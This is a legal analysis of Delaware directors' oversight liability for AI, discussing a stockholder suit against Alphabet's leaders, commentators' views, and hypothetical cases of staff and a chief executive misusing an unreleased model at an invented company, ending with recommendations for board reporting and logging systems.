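As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided whether directors can be liable for failing to oversee AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, by three WilmerHale lawyers (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). No such ruling seems to have followed by early December. In November, however, a stockholder sued Alphabet's leaders over how Google trains its models.

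### The suit against Alphabet's leaders

Phil Rosen filed his derivative suit against thirteen directors and officers, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, on 11 November 2026 in a federal court in San Jose, California. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Rosen accuses them of letting Google build its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors that it practised "responsible AI". He claims breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and misleading statements in documents sent to stockholders before they vote. He also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion on its own shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk. Alphabet had not responded by the end of November.

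Rosen says the directors had plenty of warning. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* says the complaint alleges a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) lists some of the earlier cases the complaint cites, including copyright suits going back to July 2023 and a biometric privacy case against Google that settled for $100 million. Rosen alleges that Google extracted people's voiceprints without the written consent that Illinois law requires.

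The privacy settlement is probably the strongest warning sign Rosen cites, because it shows that similar claims had already cost the company money. The copyright suits are weaker because a lawsuit is only an accusation, and AI companies have argued in many courts that training on copyrighted work is lawful. In the Boeing ruling of August 2026, Zurn wrote that a court does not infer bad faith in hindsight from a director's honest belief that the company was acting lawfully. Rosen also relies largely on his lawyers' investigation and expects to find more evidence later in the case.

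Delaware law governs the duties of Alphabet's directors even in a California court, but the judge may prefer to leave claims about those duties to a Delaware court. For example, Boeing's stockholders first sued over the door-plug accident in a federal court in Virginia, which kept their securities claims but dismissed their oversight claims because it thought the Delaware Court of Chancery was a better place to hear them.

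Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports a similar suit against Apple's directors and executives over copyrighted training material. In both suits, the stockholders challenge what they call a company strategy, not an employee's or executive's use of a model for a private or criminal purpose. Neither suit is therefore likely to settle what a board must know about how its own people use the company's models. A ruling in the Alphabet suit could still show how readily a judge treats outsiders' lawsuits as red flags.

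### What the commentators argue

Lawyers and academics have written a good deal about AI and the oversight duty, mostly about companies whose AI goes wrong, for example by refusing loans unfairly or missing fraud. They seldom discuss insiders who misuse a model, so their arguments need some adapting.

Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI changes the evidence in these cases but not the legal standard, under which directors are liable only for bad faith. Companies now use AI to look for fraud and sort complaints, so software partly determines which warnings anyone sees. A board cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appeared, but it can ignore signs that the software is failing. Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* gives the examples of alert rates that stay oddly flat and whistleblower complaints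 about things the software never flagged.

This carries over fairly well to insider misuse. If 3,000 engineers can use an unreleased model and the monitoring system has found nothing suspicious for a year, a careful director would ask whether the engineers are very well behaved or the system does not work. The clean record would be a poor red flag on its own, because honest staff would produce the same record.

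Kahana's Stanford Law School essay *The Ungovernable Machine* discusses AI systems that improve themselves with little human control. A company may disable permanent logs to make such a system run faster, or let it deploy its own code without a second person's approval. Kahana calls these design choices. A company that makes them has decided that monitoring is too burdensome, so its failure to monitor is deliberate, and a stockholder can more easily argue bad faith.

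Directors could reply that the business judgment rule protects their weighing of trade-offs. An engineer's deliberate choice also does not show that any director knew about it. Kahana accepts much of this, and thinks the claim is strongest if someone told the directors that a particular design would make the system impossible to monitor and they went ahead anyway. On this view, a board whose lawyers never mentioned SB 53 has only a governance problem, while a board that heard about the law and ignored it has "a bad faith problem". That seems too lenient on the uninformed board, because being uninformed counted against Blue Bell's directors.

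The usual defence is that AI is mostly a business risk. Coleman, King and Janvier write in *Operational AI Washing* (2026) that Delaware law imposes no liability for "flawed technology, failed investments or imperfect outcomes". They expect some stockholders to present technical disappointments as misconduct. But they also think directors must have a system for overseeing AI when it is central to the company, so they do not treat the business-risk argument as a complete defence.

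Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) criticizes the lack of a regulatory baseline for judging when directors have done enough about AI. This leaves directors uneasy, but it also helps them in court, because it is harder for a stockholder to prove that they ignored lawbreaking if no law applied. SB 53 gives the largest frontier developers at least part of a baseline.

*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that AI might be the extreme case Glasscock left open in the SolarWinds ruling, which would give stockholders another way around the business-risk defence. They would be unwise to rely on this, because no Delaware court has yet found a case extreme enough.

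The business-risk and complexity arguments both apply much better to a model that performs badly than to an employee who commits crimes with one that performs well. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that AI systems are often black boxes, which makes them hard to monitor. But a company can record who used a model and what they asked for without understanding how the model reaches its answers.

### An invented company with nine directors

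Suppose a company called Fenwright builds frontier models. It is a listed Delaware corporation with an exculpation clause, and both it and its newest unreleased model are large enough for SB 53 to apply. In its published safety framework, Fenwright promises to log every use of an unreleased model and review the logs monthly. Its board consists of the chief executive and eight outside directors, so a stockholder who wants to sue without first asking the board must show that at least five of the nine could not be impartial.

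In each of the three cases below, misuse of the model costs Fenwright $300 million and other people $5 billion. Fenwright's loss consists of $200 million in settlements with victims, $60 million in lost contracts, and $40 million for lawyers, investigators and repairs. A derivative suit can recover only Fenwright's loss, which would grow if the victims won more from the company.

A stockholder would first argue that insider misuse is a mission-critical risk for Fenwright, as food safety was for Blue Bell in the Marchand case. Fenwright sells only access to its models, and its own staff can use the most dangerous ones before anyone outside the company can. The directors would answer that their mission-critical risk is the safety of what Fenwright sells, and that every company has to worry about dishonest staff. A judge would probably side with the stockholder, because SB 53 specifically regulates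 internal use and Fenwright has made public promises about it. But this would not win the case, since Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for SolarWinds and still dismissed the suit.

The kind of harm may also matter. The D&O Diary (2026) suggests that successful oversight claims have tended to involve bodily harm, as at Blue Bell, Boeing and eXp. Fenwright's victims lose money and privacy but suffer no physical injury. Bodily harm cannot be a requirement, since a suit against Kandi's directors over bad accounting was allowed to proceed, but judges may be quicker to infer bad faith when people have died.

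### A theft, and no reports on staff use

A Fenwright researcher has permission to use an unreleased model that is very good at breaking into computers. Over eleven weeks, the researcher uses it to rob payment companies and their customers. The logs record every session, but nobody reviews them. The board's safety committee meets every quarter to hear how new models behave in tests, but it has never received a report on how staff use them.

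The researcher was stealing for private gain, so Fenwright is probably not guilty of the theft. But it has broken SB 53 by failing to do the log reviews it promised in its framework. Other people lost more than $1 billion, so the theft might also count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but only if it was a single incident and the model worked without meaningful human supervision.

No director knew about the theft or the unread logs, so the stockholder would need a no-system claim. Much would then depend on how broadly the judge described the risk. If the risk is "model safety", the board can cite its committee and SolarWinds, where two committees that did very little were enough. If the risk is "internal use of models", the board had no system for it, and the stockholder can cite the 2021 Boeing ruling, in which an audit committee that dealt with risk in general did not count as a system for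 airplane safety.

The narrower description seems better, because SB 53 lists internal use as a separate subject for the company's framework. Still, a judge might hesitate to find that directors who met every quarter to discuss dangerous models had utterly failed to oversee them. They may have honestly thought they were covering the subject.

There was no warning to compare with the harm, but the stockholder must still connect the missing reports to the loss. The directors would argue that a quarterly report could have missed an eleven-week theft. The stockholder's best answer is that a board that asked for such reports would have learned, long before the theft, that nobody was reading the logs. A monthly review might then have caught the researcher after about four weeks. If Fenwright's loss grew evenly over the eleven weeks, the last seven cost it about $191 million, which would be the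 most the stockholder could reasonably hope to recover.

The stockholder could show demand futility fairly easily if the claim were otherwise sound, because all nine directors sat on the same uninformed board. The stockholder would lose on this point if Fenwright had replaced five of them before the suit began.

The suit would have roughly an even chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. Without the promise to review logs, its chances would be poor, because the directors' defence would be much closer to the one in SolarWinds. Even with the promise, the stockholder would probably lose at trial if the directors testified convincingly that they thought the safety committee was handling the subject.

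### Two audit reports, and no response

Now suppose the researcher commits the same theft, starting in September, through a computer cluster that produces no logs. Fenwright's internal auditors had already reported such gaps to the whole board twice. In January they found that 9 percent of sessions on unreleased models left no record. In July they put the figure at 14 percent and said that Fenwright was breaking its own framework and therefore California law. According to the minutes, the directors received both reports. No director asked a question, assigned anyone to close the gap or set a deadline.

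This ignored-warning claim is much stronger than the no-system claim. The directors received a written description of a legal problem, and the proof is in board papers, which stockholders can often obtain even under Delaware's narrower inspection rules. Fenwright might argue that those rules don't cover papers that led to no action. The July report also weakens the business-risk defence. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white."

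The directors' best argument is that this was a record-keeping problem, which boards leave to managers. Zurn took that view of Boeing's long-running trouble with incorrectly certified work. If the missing logs were item 31 in a list of 60 audit findings, the directors could say they had not grasped the item's importance. A similar argument defeated the ignored-warning claim against Teligent's directors.

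The comparison with Boeing fails because Boeing's managers were working on their problem, whereas nobody at Fenwright was doing anything about the gap, which had grown by more than half in six months. The comparison with Teligent is better for the directors, but whether it worked would probably depend on the wording of the July report. If the report said that the company was breaking the law, the directors would find it hard to claim that they had missed how serious the problem was.

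They would also argue that the auditors warned of missing logs, not theft, so the reports did not match the harm closely enough to be red flags. That argument would be hard to sustain, because one of the main reasons to log the use of a dangerous model is to catch people who misuse it, and the thief used the gap the auditors had described. If the researcher had worked on a fully logged machine, the reports would have had little to do with the theft and the claim would probably fail.

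All nine directors received the reports, so the stockholder could get past the demand requirement. The result could be different if only the chief executive and the three members of the audit committee had seen them, because four compromised directors out of nine are too few to excuse demand. This gives a company an unfortunate incentive to keep bad audit reports within a small committee.

The stockholder could plausibly claim most of the $300 million, since the board had about two months after the July report to close the gap. The directors would reply that a determined thief might have found another way in. They might be right, but a thief using any logged route would have been more likely to be discovered early.

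This suit would probably survive a motion to dismiss. Its chances would be better before a judge who reads the two reports together, as McCormick did with several weak warnings in the Regions Bank case, than before one who looks for a fault in each. A trial could go either way. If the directors simply failed to read item 31, they were careless, and the exculpation clause protects them from damages for carelessness. The suit would most likely end in a settlement paid by insurers. The directors could have avoided most of this risk by asking for a plan in January, since the TransUnion ruling suggests that even a slow, incomplete repair usually defeats a claim of bad faith.

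### A chief executive with the logging switched off

In the last case, Fenwright's chief executive orders an engineer to switch off logging for one account and then uses an unreleased model against the company's critics. The model searches customers' private conversations for embarrassing material about two journalists, a state legislator and the founder of a rival company, and breaks into several email accounts. The leaks destroy the rival, whose investors bear most of the $5 billion in losses.

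Fenwright's general counsel tells five of the outside directors over dinner what the chief executive is doing. They agree it is best to leave the matter alone, and the chief executive carries on. The other three outside directors hear nothing about it.

Breaking into the email accounts is a crime, and searching the conversations probably breaks privacy law. Switching off the logs violates Fenwright's framework. The chief executive was acting partly to protect the company from its critics, so Fenwright itself may be guilty of the hacking. The directors cannot defend their silence as a business judgment, because they have no discretion to let the company commit crimes. For the same reason, whether the risk was mission-critical matters much less here than in the other two cases.

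The chief executive's best precedent is the Credit Glory ruling, in which the court described an executive's harassment as "personal malfeasance, not a misuse of his corporate office". The claim should survive even on that reasoning. Although a private feud might look similar, the chief executive needed the powers of the office to order an engineer to switch off the logs, which an ordinary researcher could not have done. McCormick's eXp ruling is worse for the chief executive, because it treats concealing wrongdoing as disloyal in itself.

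A stockholder could also sue the five directors for consciously ignoring a warning. If they had approved the hacking, or had let it go on because it was good for business, a lawbreaking claim like the one in Massey would also fit. Robert Rhee, in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, counts intentional misconduct as another form of bad faith, and that describes the chief executive's conduct well. What each person knew would matter more than the label on the claim.

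The directors would therefore dispute what they knew. One might say that the general counsel mentioned only "some logging issue", and another that they were waiting for legal advice. These accounts could spare individual directors liability, particularly if nobody took notes. They would be less convincing if the directors had done nothing for months afterwards. eXp's board did investigate, and the court still did not dismiss the claim.

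The general counsel described the misconduct while it was happening, so the warning matches the harm almost exactly. But the five directors could be liable only for losses after the night of the dinner. If the leaks had cost Fenwright $220 million by then, the directors could owe at most the remaining $80 million, while the chief executive could owe the whole $300 million.

Five compromised directors are enough to excuse demand on a board of nine, even without counting the chief executive. If only three had been at the dinner, the chief executive would be the fourth, and the stockholder would need one more. A director who earned most of their income from a consulting contract that the chief executive could cancel would probably qualify.

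On these facts the stockholder would very probably defeat a motion to dismiss and have a good chance at trial. But the facts would be far harder to prove than in the audit case, because there are no minutes of the dinner or logs of the account, and stockholders can seldom obtain private messages before they sue. The stockholder would probably need help from the general counsel, the engineer who switched off the logs, or a prosecutor, so the strongest claim of the three might never reach a court. If it did, insurers could refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and the company might recover less than it would from directors who had merely ignored an audit.

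### What a defensible reporting system would contain

Fenwright could have set up a good reporting system for a small fraction of what it lost. The August 2026 Boeing ruling is a useful guide because it describes a system that protected directors after a serious accident. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) draws several lessons from the ruling, including clear responsibility for each central risk, a way to escalate problems, and a record of how managers fixed them.

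The board should start by making a committee responsible for overseeing how staff and executives use the company's models. Coleman and colleagues recommend writing the assignment into the committee's charter, so that it stays in place when the members change. The charter should mention internal use explicitly. Fenwright's safety committee could have done this job, but nobody had told it to look beyond test results.

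The committee should receive a report at least every quarter, whether or not managers think there is anything to tell. It should cover:

- how many people can use each unreleased model, including through AI agents that act for them;
- what share of sessions the logs cover, and the reason for every gap;
- every exception to the rules, such as an account without logging, with the name of whoever allowed it and the date it ends;
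- suspicious uses, what investigators found and how long they took;
- unsolved problems from earlier reports, each with a person responsible and a deadline.

Fenwright's report might say that logs covered 91 percent of sessions, that the missing 9 percent came from one research cluster, and that the head of infrastructure would fix the gap by 1 March. The directors would then know to ask in March whether the gap had been fixed, even if they did not know how the cluster worked.

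The minutes should record what the directors asked, when they expect a written answer and when they will return to the subject. According to Coleman and colleagues, a minute saying that an officer gave an update and "no action was taken" protects nobody. Good minutes are easy to fake, however, so the committee should also test whether the oversight system works. Boeing had staff deliberately leave debris on aircraft to see whether inspectors would find it. An AI company could likewise have a trusted employee stage harmless misuse of a model and report to the committee how long it took anyone to notice.

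Some events are too urgent to wait for the next quarter, so an AI company should write down which ones its managers must report within 24 hours, as Boeing did for serious safety incidents. The list should include evidence that an employee has used a model to commit a crime and any attempt to switch off logging for an unreleased model.

The directors also need a way to get information without going through the chief executive. Nvidia had said that a review found no evidence that its chips were diverted to China. In *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, Tian (2026) asked whether the review reported to independent directors or to management. A stockholder's lawyer would ask the same about any investigation of a chief executive's use of a model. The head of model security should therefore meet the committee regularly without the chief executive present, and the chief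 executive should need the committee's consent to dismiss that person. The committee should also be able to hire its own investigators.

An automatic alert would help even more, because it does not depend on an employee's courage. If anyone switches off logging, the system can notify the committee's chair at once and keep a copy of the record where the chief executive cannot delete it. Researchers may resent this monitoring, and the logs will contain company secrets that must be protected, so it makes sense to limit the strictest controls to the most capable unreleased models and to the few people who can change the controls themselves.

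None of this would have stopped Fenwright's chief executive if the alert had gone only to directors who were at the dinner. Alerts should also go to at least one person whom neither the chief executive nor a few directors can silence, such as an outside assessor who has the right to address the whole board.
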